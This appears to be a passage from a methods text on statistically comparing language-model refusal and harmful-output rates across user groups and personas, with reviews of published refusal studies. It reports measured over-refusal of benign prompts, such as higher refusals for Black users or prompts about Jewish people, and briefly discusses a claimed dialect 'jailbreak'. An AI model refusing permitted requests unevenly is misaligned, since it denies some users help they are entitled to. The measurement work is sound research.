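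In their simulations, the default priors pulled the estimates too far towards zero, and the intervals missed the true values too often. However, the simulated treatments had strong effects, which put any prior centred on zero at a disadvantage. Differences in refusals between groups are usually smaller. An evaluator who uses priors should place them symmetrically on the groups, so that no group serves as the reference, and repeat the analysis with a wider prior.

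### Prompts that never fail

In a nested design, a prompt with no failures is evidence that its group fails less often. Dropping such prompts would invalidate the comparison, just as keeping only prompts that an earlier model failed on does. In the invented example, only touchy prompts would remain, so any difference between the groups in how common touchy prompts are would disappear.

In a crossed design, a prompt that never fails in either group tells us nothing about the ratio. Let $T_i$ be prompt $i$'s total failures across both groups and $R$ the rate ratio. In a Poisson model with equal repeats and no random slope,

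$$Y_{iB}\mid T_i\sim\text{Binomial}\!\left(T_i,\frac{R}{1+R}\right).$$

Because the prompt's intercept has cancelled, a prompt with no failures to divide between the groups ($T_i=0$) has no effect on the estimated ratio of failure rates, but it does change the difference. If the average difference over 50 prompts is 0.04, adding 150 prompts with no failures in either group reduces it to 0.01 and leaves the ratio unchanged. The difference therefore depends on how many such prompts the evaluator included.

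Medical statisticians have long disagreed about whether to keep studies with no events in either arm. Ju and colleagues quote an argument that such studies are evidence of no difference and that removing them may bias the result. *A comparison of seven random‐effects models for meta‐analyses* reanalysed 17 studies, five of them without events, and found that excluding those five slightly changed the results, and only for models that also use comparisons between studies. *Utilization of the evidence from studies with no events in meta-analyses* notes that the risk difference is still defined for such studies, although tests based on it have low power.

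The method determines whether these clusters stay in the analysis. *Analysis of multicenter clinical trials with very low event rates* (Kim, Troxel and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed a trial in which only 80 of about 6,000 smokers at 54 companies quit. A separate fixed effect for each company would have excluded 1,116 people, while a random intercept kept everyone. The Mantel–Haenszel method, which combines the odds ratios from separate companies, used between 27% and 71% of the participants, depending on the comparison.

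Kim and colleagues say that the random-intercept model's estimates were distinctly different from the Mantel–Haenszel estimates, but the main discrepancy looks like a misprint. The odds ratio for one treatment is 1.95 under Mantel–Haenszel and 0.51 under the random-intercept model, and $1/1.95 \approx 0.51$. The intervals are also reciprocals of each other. The other ratios were similar under both methods, as we would expect if companies without events carry little information about the ratio.

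In Kim and colleagues' simulations, random intercepts generally worked best, but every method did badly when the event rate was 2% and there were 500 or fewer participants, which is about ten events or fewer in total.

When many prompts can never fail, a normal distribution of intercepts fits poorly. *ZIBGLMM* describes a model that estimates the share of clusters in a separate class with extremely low risk. Prompts that always fail cause the same problem at the other extreme. When nearly every count is 0 or $K$, the estimated variance can become very large. In one refusal study, the prompt variance was near 100.

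### Effects within a prompt and on average

The group coefficient in a mixed model is a conditional effect, which compares the groups for a prompt with a given intercept. A user population experiences the marginal effect, which compares failure rates averaged over all prompts.

With a log link, the relation is simple. Gory, Craigmile and MacEachern (2016), in *Marginally Interpretable Generalized Linear Mixed Models*, show that a normal random intercept raises the log of the average rate by half its variance. The marginal rate ratio is therefore

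$$\frac{e^{\mu_B+\sigma_B^2/2}}{e^{\mu_A+\sigma_A^2/2}}=e^{\mu_B-\mu_A}\times e^{(\sigma_B^2-\sigma_A^2)/2}.$$

If the prompts vary equally in both groups, the last factor is 1 and the two ratios are equal. If the standard deviations are 1.5 for group B and 1.0 for group A, the factor is $e^{0.625}=1.87$. Group B's average failure rate could then be 87% higher even if typical prompts failed equally often in both groups, because group B has more prompts with very high failure rates.

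A random slope can have the same effect in a crossed design. With the groups coded as −0.5 and 0.5, the marginal ratio is the conditional ratio multiplied by $e^{\text{Cov}(r_i,s_i)}$, where $r_i$ is the prompt's intercept and $s_i$ its slope. If their standard deviations are 1 and 0.5 and their correlation is 0.5, this factor is 1.28. Removing the correlation to help the model converge also removes the difference between the two ratios from the fitted model, which is a reason to compare the fitted averages with the raw failure rates.

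With a logit link, the two effects differ even when the variances are equal. According to *Analyzing Incomplete Discrete Longitudinal Clinical Trial Data*, the conditional log odds ratio is larger than the marginal one by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1+0.346\,\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the intercepts have a standard deviation of 2 and the conditional odds ratio is 3. The factor is 1.54, so the marginal odds ratio should be about $e^{1.10/1.54}=2.04$. Calculating the averages numerically gives nearly the same answer.

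| | Group A | Group B | Rate ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with an intercept of zero | 5.0% | 13.6% | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Average over prompts | 13.4% | 24.3% | 1.8 | 2.1 |

At a variance of 100, the factor is 6, and a conditional odds ratio of 20 shrinks to about 1.65. The distinction hardly matters when clusters differ little, as in Kim and colleagues' simulations, where the factors are 1.014 and 1.045 (printed as 0.014 and 0.045). *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) adds that the discrepancy under a logit link also depends on the failure rates and disappears when the condition has no effect.

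### What to report

Readers need the average failure rate in each group, the difference and the ratio, each with an interval. To get the averages from a fitted model, the analyst must average the predicted probabilities over the distribution of the random intercepts. Setting those intercepts to zero gives the first row of the table above, which many readers would mistake for the average in the second row.

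For the crossed version of the invented example, with 200 prompts and ten repeats, a report might give failure rates of 10% for group A and 13% for group B. With the variances used earlier, the difference is 3 percentage points (1 to 5) and the rate ratio is 1.30 (1.08 to 1.56). The report should also give the estimated variances of the prompt intercepts and slopes.

The report should then name the population the intervals describe, such as other prompts written by the same procedure and sent to the same model version with the same sampling settings. If each group had only one wording, the intervals apply only to those two wordings. If failure rates vary across wordings with a standard deviation of 0.03, extending the claim to other wordings would widen the interval for the difference to −6 to 12 points.

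### More than two groups

With several groups, one regression should estimate all the coefficients together, which guarantees that the ratios between groups are consistent. Separate fits for each pair can use different variances and give inconsistent ratios, like the published income ratios for Fair-Speech.

Six groups allow 15 pairwise comparisons. If none of the groups differ, testing every pair at the 5% level produces at least one false positive more than a third of the time. An evaluator can first test whether the groups differ at all and then adjust the individual comparisons. Holm's method compares the smallest of the 15 p-values with $0.05/15$, the next with $0.05/14$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Comparing each group with the average of all six instead reduces the number of tests to six.

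Partial pooling is an alternative that treats the groups' effects as draws from one distribution. If a group's estimated effect has standard error $e$ and the true effects have standard deviation $\tau$, the model keeps a share

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+e^2}$$

of the group's distance from the overall average. Suppose $\tau=0.2$ and a group's failure rate is 2.2 times the average, which is 0.8 on the log scale. With a standard error of 0.4, the model keeps a fifth of that distance and the ratio falls to 1.17. With a standard error of 0.1, it keeps four-fifths and the ratio is 1.90.

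Shrinkage reduces false alarms when a model compares many groups. UK AISI states that its models need no correction for multiple comparisons because they estimate all parameters at once, but a single regression with fixed effects does that too, and it produces as many false alarms as estimating them separately. Shrinkage can also hide serious mistreatment of a small group with little data. Publishing the unpooled estimates alongside the pooled ones lets readers see when this may have happened.

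### Checking the fitted model

Ordinary residuals are hard to read when most counts are zero. It is better to simulate perhaps 1,000 datasets from the fitted model, drawing new prompt intercepts each time, and find where each observed count ranks among the simulated counts for the same observation. If the model fits, the ranks are spread evenly. The R package DHARMa automates this and breaks ties between equal counts at random.

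The same simulations show how many prompts should have no failures under each model. In the invented example, 160 of the 200 prompts in each group never fail. A binomial model without prompt intercepts predicts only 70 prompts with no failures. A beta-binomial with the correct mean and intraclass correlation predicts 143, which is still too few because it assumes a smooth range of failure rates, while the invented prompts come in only two kinds.

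The evaluator should also let each group have its own prompt variance, as in the last formula above, and see whether the estimates differ. If the variances are unequal but the model assumes they are equal, the group coefficient can absorb part of the difference in spread. This check matters most when the groups' prompts come from different authors or sources.

Finally, the evaluator can refit the model leaving out one prompt family at a time. If removing one of 20 families reduces the gap from 3 points to 1, that family accounts for most of the gap.

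### Equality needs a margin

A non-significant gap doesn't show that a language model treats the groups equally. In the nested version of the invented example, the standard error is 0.021, so an observed gap of 0.03 is not significant. But the 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.07, so group B's failure rate could be as much as 7 percentage points higher than group A's.

Under the HiBayES rule, two results count as equivalent if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. A small sample in one group makes this more likely because it widens that group's interval. Suppose group A has a failure rate of 0.10 with an interval from 0.07 to 0.13, and group B, with only ten prompts, has a failure rate of 0.15 with an interval from 0.02 to 0.28. They count as equivalent, although group B could easily fail twice as often as group A.

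To support a claim of equality, the evaluator has to choose an equivalence margin before seeing the results. The margin is the largest gap that would not matter, for example 2 percentage points. The groups then count as equivalent if the whole 90% interval for the gap lies between −2 and 2 points. A 90% interval is enough because the method uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each limit.

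The nested design with 200 prompts per group could never pass, since its 90% interval extends 3.5 points on each side. The crossed design's interval extends about 1.6 points, so it would pass only if the observed gap were below about 0.4 points. If the true gap is zero and the wordings have no effects of their own, 80% power requires about 430 prompts in the crossed design and 1,930 per group in the nested one.

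The margin also needs a scale that suits the failure rate. A margin of 2 percentage points is strict when a model refuses 40% of requests, but it would allow harmful output rates of 0.5% for one group and 2% for another. For rare failures, a limit on the rate ratio, such as 0.8 to 1.25, makes more sense, though showing that the ratio falls within that limit requires many more failures.

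## Checking the result with simpler methods

If a mixed model's formula omits a term required by the study design, the model can converge and pass its checks but still give the wrong standard error. Several simpler methods estimate the gap between groups without random effects, and comparing their standard errors with the mixed model's can reveal the missing term. In 2024, Miller brought two of these methods, clustered and paired standard errors, into language-model evaluation from the social sciences, where they were already routine.

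### Cluster-robust standard errors and estimating equations

A cluster-robust standard error starts from a plain average or an ordinary regression that ignores clustering. It then adds up the residuals within each cluster before squaring them. For the average of $n$ scores $s_{ic}$, where $c$ is the cluster, Miller's formula amounts to

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i}(s_{ic}-\bar s)\Big)^2.$$

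Independent residuals tend to cancel within a cluster. If the responses to a prompt fail together, their residuals add up and the standard error grows.

In the nested version of the invented example, a prompt's residuals sum to its failure count minus 1, which has a variance of 4.5. The squares of these sums add up to about 900 over 200 prompts, and dividing by $2{,}000^2$ gives 0.000225. The square root is the standard error for one group, 0.015 as before, but the analyst didn't have to estimate an intraclass correlation.

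Clustering matters more on some tests than on others. On MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, Miller found that accounting for clustering made the standard error 1.88 times as large. On RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, the factor was only 1.10.

Cluster-robust inference allows responses to be correlated in any way within a cluster, but it assumes that the clusters are independent of each other and that the analyst knows which cluster each response belongs to (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022, *Cluster-Robust Inference*). If the prompts come from 20 templates, the templates are the clusters. The estimated gap between groups is marginal, meaning that it is averaged over the templates.

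When prompts and wordings are crossed, clustering by only one of them ignores correlation among results that share the other. Two-way clustering adds the variance estimate clustered by prompt to the one clustered by wording, then subtracts the one clustered by their combination to avoid counting it twice. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that the resulting variance estimate can be negative and that the theory is still developing.

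Generalised estimating equations also estimate a marginal gap, but they weight the clusters using an assumed correlation within them, called the working correlation. The robust standard errors remain valid in large samples even if this assumption is wrong. The assumption affects the weights when prompts have unequal numbers of repeats. A plain average gives a prompt with 100 repeats ten times the weight of a prompt with 10. With a working correlation of 0.44, the prompt with 100 repeats gets only 1.11 times the weight, because the extra repeats add little information. If heavily repeated prompts also fail more often, the two weightings estimate different failure rates, so the analyst should choose one in advance.

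### Resampling whole prompts

A cluster bootstrap simulates drawing a new set of prompts. In a crossed design with 200 prompts, the analyst draws 200 of them with replacement, keeps all their responses under both group conditions, and recalculates the gap between groups. After 2,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the gaps is the interval. In a nested design, the analyst resamples each group's prompts separately. If prompts come in families, the analyst must draw whole families. The speech baseline's bootstrap resampled utterances when it should have resampled speakers.

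The bootstrap assumes that the clusters are independent draws from a population and that there are enough of them to represent it. If one group has no failures, its failure rate is zero in every round, so the interval for that rate has no width.

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, where a formula gives the same answer. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities without a convenient formula, such as a rate ratio corrected for a judge's errors.

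Keeping both conditions together in each draw can change the result considerably. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares two training runs of a coding model on the same 500 tasks. Resampling the tasks separately for each run showed no meaningful difference. Using the same resampled tasks for both runs put the difference 1.7 standard errors from zero, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5.

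### Differences within each prompt

The paired analysis is the simplest check for a crossed design with two groups. For each of the 200 prompts, the analyst subtracts the failure rate under condition A from the rate under condition B to get a difference $d_i$. The average of these differences is the estimated gap, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by $\sqrt{200}$.

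With the invented example's variances for the gap and for the repeats, this gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(d_i)=0.01+\frac{2\times0.05}{10}=0.02,\qquad \text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.02}{200}}=0.010.$$

This is the crossed-design standard error from the full variance formula, but the analyst can compute it directly from the spread of the 200 differences, without separating real variation in the gap from randomness in the responses. The paired analysis therefore accounts for the random slope without fitting one. It estimates the difference in average failure rates over similar prompts, and it assumes that the prompts are independent and numerous enough for their average difference to be roughly normal.

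If the prompts come from templates, the analyst can first average the differences within each template. With 20 templates, and with differences between templates accounting for half of the slope variance, this gives the standard error of 0.018 found earlier. The 95% interval should then extend 2.09 standard errors on each side, because it is calculated from only 20 averages.

The analyst can't measure the effect of a wording from differences between prompts. With five wordings per group, the analyst can calculate a failure rate for each wording and compare the five rates in one group with the five in the other. If wordings vary with a standard deviation of 0.03, this comparison has a standard error of 0.020. The full formula gives 0.021 because it also includes how much the gap between groups varies from prompt to prompt.

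Pairing and repeats together can detect smaller differences than either can alone. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, and two models that each answer about half of them correctly. An unpaired comparison with one answer per question needs a difference of 11 percentage points to reach significance. Either pairing or averaging many answers per question reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

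### Swapping the group labels

A permutation test measures how often a gap as large as the observed one would arise if the group labels had no effect. In a crossed design with ten responses per group to each prompt, the analyst shuffles the labels among each prompt's 20 responses and recalculates the average gap. The analyst repeats this 10,000 times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the observed one in either direction.

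The test assumes that a prompt's responses would be exchangeable if the group had no effect. Collecting all of group A's responses on Monday and all of group B's on Tuesday would break that assumption if the model changed overnight. The test doesn't require normal distributions or a random sample of prompts.

Shuffling the responses tests the hypothesis that the group makes no difference on any of these prompts. Rejecting that hypothesis doesn't establish an average gap across new prompts. In the earlier unlucky sample, seven prompts were touchy only for group B and one only for group A, which produced a gap of 0.015 although the population had none. The test gives a p-value of about 0.04 for that sample. Rejecting the hypothesis is correct, because the group does matter for eight prompts, but another 200 prompts could just as easily show a gap in the other direction.

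The analyst can instead toss a coin for each prompt to decide whether to swap its two failure counts, keeping each count whole. The p-value for the same sample is then about 0.13, as in the paired analysis, because the shuffled gaps now reflect how much the differences vary between prompts. With many prompts, this version also works as an approximate test of the average gap across similar prompts, but it is exact only for the hypothesis of no effect on the prompts tested.

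A permutation test in this form gives a p-value but no interval. For an interval that applies only to these prompts, the standard error should include just the randomness of the responses, which gives 0.0071 in the invented example. Wang recommends estimating that randomness from the variance within each question. Some evaluators instead run the whole test several times and measure the spread of the overall scores, which is far less reliable. In Wang's example with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of that estimate was about 500 times that of the within-question estimate.

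### A mixed model that reproduces the paired result

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) relates these methods to a mixed model that gives each language model a fixed effect and each question a random intercept. The mixed model's test is equivalent to Miller's paired test when there are two language models, and when there are more it can first test whether any of them differ. In a simulation with four equally good language models, testing all six pairs separately produced at least one false alarm 19.2% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the single overall test.

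The real data were six language models' answers to the same 1,497 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Mandujano Reyes first fitted a random intercept for subject alone and got a standard error of 0.0157 for the difference between two models, close to the unpaired value. Adding a random intercept for each question reduced the standard error to 0.0130, compared with 0.0128 in the paired test of the best and worst models.

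The improvement comes from a smaller residual variance. Without question intercepts, the residual variance was 0.1834 because it included differences between questions. Adding the intercepts reduced it to 0.1265, which gives $\sqrt{2\times0.1265/1497}=0.0130$. Mandujano Reyes now attributes the discrepancy to the missing question intercepts, though an earlier draft described it as a disagreement between two defensible models.

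Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly in the paired tests, and three still did after correction for multiple comparisons. Two of those three also differed significantly in the mixed model after correction. The third narrowly missed the threshold of 0.0033 with a p-value of 0.0034, so the two methods do not meaningfully disagree about it.

The mixed model also gave every pair the same standard error, 0.0130, whereas the paired standard errors ranged from 0.0113 to 0.0140. The smallest was for Yi-6B and its chat version, which tend to get the same questions right. Some pairs of groups may likewise be more alike than others, and separate paired analyses allow for that automatically.

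An evaluator who applies this formula to repeated responses has to average the repeats first or add a random slope. Mandujano Reyes had one answer per model and question, so the residual already included any variation in the gap from question to question. If ten repeats were entered as separate rows, a model with only question intercepts would leave that variation out.

Mandujano Reyes also presents Miller's formula for clustered differences as a special case of the mixed model. The two agree only if the gap between language models is the same in every subject. The language models share each subject's intercept, so it cancels in the difference. Miller's formula also accounts for a gap that varies by subject, and the mixed model needs a random slope for subject to do the same.

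### Where each approach is stronger

A mixed model is most useful when a design crosses several sources of variation, such as prompts, wordings and families. If some prompts lack usable responses for one group, a paired analysis drops them, but a mixed model can still use the remaining responses to those prompts. When a study compares many groups and some are small, a mixed model can also use data from the other groups to estimate the small ones, through partial pooling.

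A mixed model's variance estimates also help with planning the next study. NIST gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a set of language models had similar averages, about 83%. The variance estimates showed that questions about tables varied more in difficulty, while answers to the same question about logical fallacies were less consistent. A follow-up study would therefore gain more from adding new questions about tables and repeating the questions about logical fallacies.

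With two groups, a balanced crossed design and a few hundred prompts, the paired analysis is the safer choice for the main result. It estimates the average gap directly, can't fail to converge, and doesn't assume that the prompts' failure rates follow a particular distribution. The mixed model can then estimate the variances. If only a few prompts ever fail, the normal approximation behind the paired interval is poor, and the permutation test is more reliable.

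Mixed models can also fail without an obvious sign. When Mandujano Reyes simulated weakly clustered yes-or-no scores, one fit estimated both random-effect variances as zero, which reduced the model to an ordinary regression that did not detect the clustering. The published simulation calculates Miller's clustered standard error directly instead of using a mixed model.

### Rules for few clusters

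The reliability of the usual cluster-robust standard errors depends on the number of independent clusters in each group, however many responses they contain. These standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, or when a few clusters are much larger than the rest. Lin gives about 20 clusters as a common threshold but adds that no single number is safe for every design.

Below that threshold, the analyst should use a bias-corrected standard error and a t distribution. One correction described by MacKinnon and colleagues is equivalent to a jackknife, which recalculates the gap with each cluster left out in turn. They also recommend routinely using the wild cluster bootstrap. It fits a linear regression with the gap set to zero, reverses the signs of all the residuals in each cluster with probability one half, and records how large a test statistic arises by chance.

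With five families in a crossed design, the percentile interval from an ordinary cluster bootstrap is too narrow. It extends about 1.75 standard errors on each side of the gap, when it should extend 2.78. Lin recommends the bootstrap as a sensitivity analysis and cites simulations, with questions grouped by passage, in which corrected standard errors were more accurate.

Permutation tests remain exact with few clusters, but they may be unable to reach significance. With five families, swapping labels in whole families gives only 32 arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/32=0.0625$. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six families.

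When there are fewer than five independent AI models, Lin advises treating comparisons as descriptive and not generalising beyond the models tested. A mixed model has the same limitation when it is fitted to so few AI models.

A placebo test can show whether the chosen standard errors are too small. In a nested design, the analyst assigns fake group labels to prompts at random, runs the planned analysis, and repeats this many times. About 5% of the fake gaps should be significant at the 5% level. If the prompts come in families, all prompts in a family should get the same fake label. MacKinnon and colleagues caution against using these results to choose the clustering level, because that makes the final intervals less conservative than fixing the level beforehand.

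### When the methods disagree

Small differences in standard errors are normal. In the invented example, the paired standard error varies by about 12% from one sample of prompts to another. Larger differences usually have an identifiable cause.

| Result | Likely cause | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Paired standard error well above the mixed model's | Missing random slope | Add the slope or use the paired result |
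| Mixed model's standard error close to the unpaired one in a crossed design | Missing prompt intercept | Add the intercept |
| Standard error much larger when clustered by family than by prompt | The gap or failure rate varies between families | Cluster by family |
| Mixed model's odds ratio larger than the average failure rates imply | Conditional and marginal effects differ | Both can be correct |
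| Gap significant when responses are shuffled but not in the paired analysis | The group matters for some of these prompts | Limit the claim to these prompts |

Długosz and colleagues first tested each effect using the standard error from a single mixed-model fit. They then resampled whole question templates 2,000 times and refitted the model each time. The two methods disagreed about significance for 14 of 132 effects, and 11 of those were significant only in the single fit. Five of those 11 came with convergence warnings.

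A missing random slope may explain some of the other differences between the model's results and the bootstrap's. The model gave each template its own intercept but assumed that changing the names and numbers had the same effect on every template. The bootstrap resamples templates, which allows that effect to vary. This would widen the intervals and remove some significant results. Długosz and colleagues relied on the bootstrap, which is the better choice if the effect does vary.

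Other disagreements arise only because a result is near the significance threshold. For example, one effect that was significant only under the bootstrap had a p-value of 0.0495. Changing the method can't settle such a case, so the evaluator should report the analysis chosen in advance, give the other interval beside it and describe the evidence as borderline. If the direction or approximate size of the gap still depends on the method after these checks, the data don't support a firm claim about it, and the next step is to collect more prompts, families or wordings.

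## What published refusal studies show about group differences

Six studies from 2025 and 2026 compare how often language models refuse requests or give harmful answers across users, personas, the people a prompt is about, or kinds of conversation. None of their main analyses uses a Poisson model. Two studies fit mixed models, and most of the others compare percentages or pooled counts.

Most of the models tested were small and open-weight, and no study included the strongest models of late 2026. The findings may not hold for those models, because refusal rates can change greatly between versions. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) asked models to judge whether texts were offensive. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time, and Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%.

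### Stated identity on shared prompts

*Dialect vs Demographics*, by Irti Haq and Belén Saldías, is the study closest to the speech-recognition analyses. They took 2,219 unfinished sentences about gender, race, politics and religion from BOLD, a prompt collection based on Wikipedia, and asked two open-weight models for a one-sentence response to each. They ran each sentence once under each of six conditions. In three, the user gave a short biography, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", with "White" or "Singaporean" replacing "Black" in the other two. The other three conditions had no biography and gave the instruction in standard English, African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or Singlish.

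Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused, so the refusal results come from Gemma 3 12B alone. They cover 2,201 of the sentences.

| Condition | Flagged refusals | Rate | Explicit refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black biography | 637 | 28.9% | 7 |
| White biography | 455 | 20.7% | 15 |
| Singaporean biography | 414 | 18.8% | 6 |
| AAVE, no biography | 119 | 5.4% | 3 |
| Standard English, no biography | 100 | 4.5% | 5 |
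| Singlish, no biography | 18 | 0.8% | 2 |

Haq and Saldías fitted a logistic model with a random intercept for each prompt. Stating a Black identity rather than a White one raised the probability of refusal by 7.5 percentage points on average. The raw gap was 8.3 points.

The mixed-effects model has no random slope, but the published counts allow a rough paired check. Gemma refused 706 prompts under some of the six conditions but not others. It refused only 18 prompts in Singlish, so it refused at most 18 under all six. Together, these give at most about 725 prompts that it refused under at least one condition. It refused 637 of these for the Black user, so it refused at most about 90 for the White user but not for the Black user. Its total for the Black user is 182 higher than for the White user, so it refused at most about 270 for the Black user but not for the White user.

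With those numbers, the paired standard error of the gap is at most 0.85 points. The gap is more than nine standard errors from zero, so the choice of prompts doesn't explain it. Some prompts share a subject (several of the published examples are about anarchism), but the design effect would have to reach about 25 for the 95% interval to include zero. Each identity has only one wording, so the result is limited to these biographies.

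For AAVE, the table doesn't support the study's other main claim, that dialect acts as a "jailbreak" that gets past safety filters. Refusals fall sharply when a dialect replaces the biography, but they fall just as sharply when plain standard English does. AAVE had slightly more refusals than plain English, and only Singlish had fewer. The biography itself seems to matter most. Adding the White one raised the refusal rate by 16 points, about twice the gap between the Black and White users.

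### A prompt variance of 100

The prompt intercepts in this model have an estimated variance of 100.4. A logistic model fixes the remaining variance on its underlying scale at $\pi^2/3=3.29$, so the share that lies between prompts is

$$\frac{100.4}{100.4+3.29}=0.97.$$

The standard deviation is about 10 on the log-odds scale. The odds of refusal for a prompt one standard deviation above the mean would be about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) times the odds for a typical prompt.

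This figure probably arises because a normal distribution must be extremely wide to fit so many prompts with no refusals. Only 706 prompts had mixed results and at most 18 were always refused, which leaves about two-thirds that Gemma never refused under any condition.

This makes the odds ratios hard to interpret. For prompts about gender, the model's odds ratio for the Black biography against the White one is 8.0, with an interval from 4.0 to 16.1. An ordinary logistic regression with the same terms, but without the prompt intercept, gives 1.7. The 8.0 is the effect within a prompt. An odds ratio of 8 would raise a 50% chance of refusal to 89%, but a one-in-a-million chance to only eight in a million. Most prompts are closer to the second case.

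The average effect of 7.5 points means the same thing however the model divides the variance, and readers can compare it with the raw rates.

Haq and Saldías also repeated the comparison using only the prompts with mixed results and reported a test statistic of $z=11.32$. This selection roughly triples the gap, to about 26 points, because it removes the prompts on which Gemma treated everyone the same. The same test on all the prompts gives a $z$ of about 6.4. Both tests ignore the pairing, and the 26-point gap applies only to prompts selected for their results.

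### Refusals that were requests for more text

Only 38 of the 1,743 flagged refusals were explicit. The other 1,705 were what Haq and Saldías call soft refusals, such as asking the user for the full prompt. The prompts were fragments like "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion", so that request is understandable.

The study counts these replies as refusals because the user didn't get the requested sentence, and it argues that a real need for more context would not depend on the user's race. This is a good reason to treat the gap as unequal help, but it doesn't show that a safety filter caused the gap. Explicit refusals would be better evidence of a filter, and they went in the opposite direction, with 15 for the White user and 7 for the Black user. If the two refusal rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 13% of the time.

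In a manual audit of 504 responses, the keyword rule for flagging refusals produced no false flags and missed only two or three refusals. The published miss rate of 1.5% is too low for the full dataset because the audit sampled flagged responses much more heavily than unflagged ones. Reweighting gives a miss rate of roughly 5% to 9%, which would not cast doubt on the main gap unless the misses were concentrated in one condition.

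### Personas across 16 models

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested far more conditions, combining 15 personas, nine prompt templates and three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, judging politeness and judging offensiveness. Running every combination on every text would have been too expensive, so they drew ten random combinations of persona and template for each of 12,701 texts. They gave the resulting 127,010 prompts to 16 open-weight models at temperature 0.

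The prompts ask about a persona, not the user. For example, they ask whether "a Black person" would classify a text as offensive. A model might decline to guess what a whole group thinks but still help a Black user with the same task. The study therefore measures something different from *Dialect vs Demographics*, although both report refusal rates by race.

Across the models, the average refusal rate was 14.7% for the Black persona, 12.3% for the White persona, and between 8% and 9% for the transgender and Muslim personas. It was between 4% and 5% for the man, woman, atheist and able-bodied personas. Naming either race thus changed the refusal rate more than switching between the two did.

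These averages depend heavily on two old models. On the offensiveness task, the two Llama 2 models produced 70% of the refusals from all 16 models. Six models refused less than 0.5% of the time on every task, which leaves little room for differences between personas.

The regression is a logistic model with separate effects for persona, template, task and model, but no interaction between persona and model. It therefore gives one coefficient for the Black persona, 2.62 relative to the atheist one, as if the effect were equally large in every model. It also has no term for the text, although each text appears 160 times across the 16 models. This omission shouldn't bias the comparison of raw rates, because the personas were assigned at random within texts, but it means the analysis can't show whether a few texts account for most of the persona effect.

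The coefficient for Qwen2.5-32B is −19.34, a sign of separation, since that model never refused. Qwen2.5-7B has the same coefficient, but its published refusal rate on the offensiveness task is 0.19%, or about 89 refusals. Models with similar rates have coefficients between −8 and −10, so either the rate or the coefficient for Qwen2.5-7B must be wrong.

Some of the responses flagged as refusals could be ordinary answers, because the keyword rule flags any response that starts with "no," and many of the questions start with "Would a". Nobody checked the labels by hand. For Qwen1.5-32B and Gemma 2 9B, almost all the flagged responses came from the three templates that let the model answer freely, where a "no," opening is most likely.

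Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work has overestimated persona effects, which "might be due to other factors". Their evidence is that model choice and task choice explain more of the variation in refusals than the persona does. But that ranking depends on which models they included, because when refusal rates range from 0% to 87% across models, almost any other factor would look small. The Black persona still had more than three times the average refusal rate of the man persona, and random assignment rules out model or task as the reason. The study also shows that a persona effect measured on one model may not exist in another.

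### Different prompts for each group

Groups can also be defined by the people a prompt is about. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models (their results tables list 22) on four benchmarks. Their group comparisons rely mainly on ToxiGen, which has about 251,000 machine-generated statements, half of them toxic, about 13 groups. Each statement concerns one group, so prompts are nested within groups and their severity can differ between groups.

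Models refuse toxic prompts more often than harmless ones in most cases, so a group with more toxic prompts will tend to have a higher refusal rate. To correct for this, Al Hasan and Biswas recalculate each group's refusal rate as if its share of toxic prompts matched the whole benchmark. Let $\pi_C$ be the toxic share among prompts about group $C$, and $\pi$ the share overall. If a model refuses a share $R_T$ of the group's toxic prompts and $R_B$ of its benign ones, the observed rate minus the adjusted rate is

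$$\Delta=(\pi_C-\pi)(R_T-R_B).$$

Suppose 55% of the prompts about a group are toxic, compared with 50% overall, and a model refuses 30% of the toxic ones and 6% of the benign ones. The observed refusal rate is 19.2%, the adjusted rate is 18.0%, and $\Delta$ is 1.2 points.

The formula shows that $\Delta$ measures only the effect of the mix of prompts. The table of results nevertheless describes positive values as "over-protection" of a group. A model could refuse one group's prompts twice as often as another's and have a $\Delta$ of zero for both, as long as both had the average share of toxic prompts. In ToxiGen the shares are nearly equal, so the values are small. The largest in the table is 1.16 points. (The text gives 2.16 for Teuken, but the table has nothing above 0.88 for that model.)

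The adjustment also does not affect the study's main group findings, which concern over-refusal and harmful compliance. Al Hasan and Biswas calculate over-refusal from benign prompts only and harmful compliance from toxic prompts only, so neither rate depends on the share of prompts that are toxic. Both rates can still reflect differences in severity within each category, such as cruder toxic statements about one group or benign statements that come closer to a stereotype.

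Some of the differences in over-refusal are large. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of benign prompts about Jewish people, compared with 8.6% of all benign prompts. Each group had nearly 10,000 benign prompts, so ordinary sampling error can't explain this gap. Differences in severity might explain it, and so might families of similar statements, because the published intervals treat every statement as independent.

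The differences in harmful compliance are much weaker. One highlighted contrast is between Llama 3.1 8B's rates of 0.20% (about 19 responses) for prompts about women and 0.04% (about 4) for prompts about Muslims. Taken alone, this difference would have a p-value of about 0.003. But 13 groups form 78 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for that many comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0006. The two judges also disagreed about this model's overall rate by a factor of ten.

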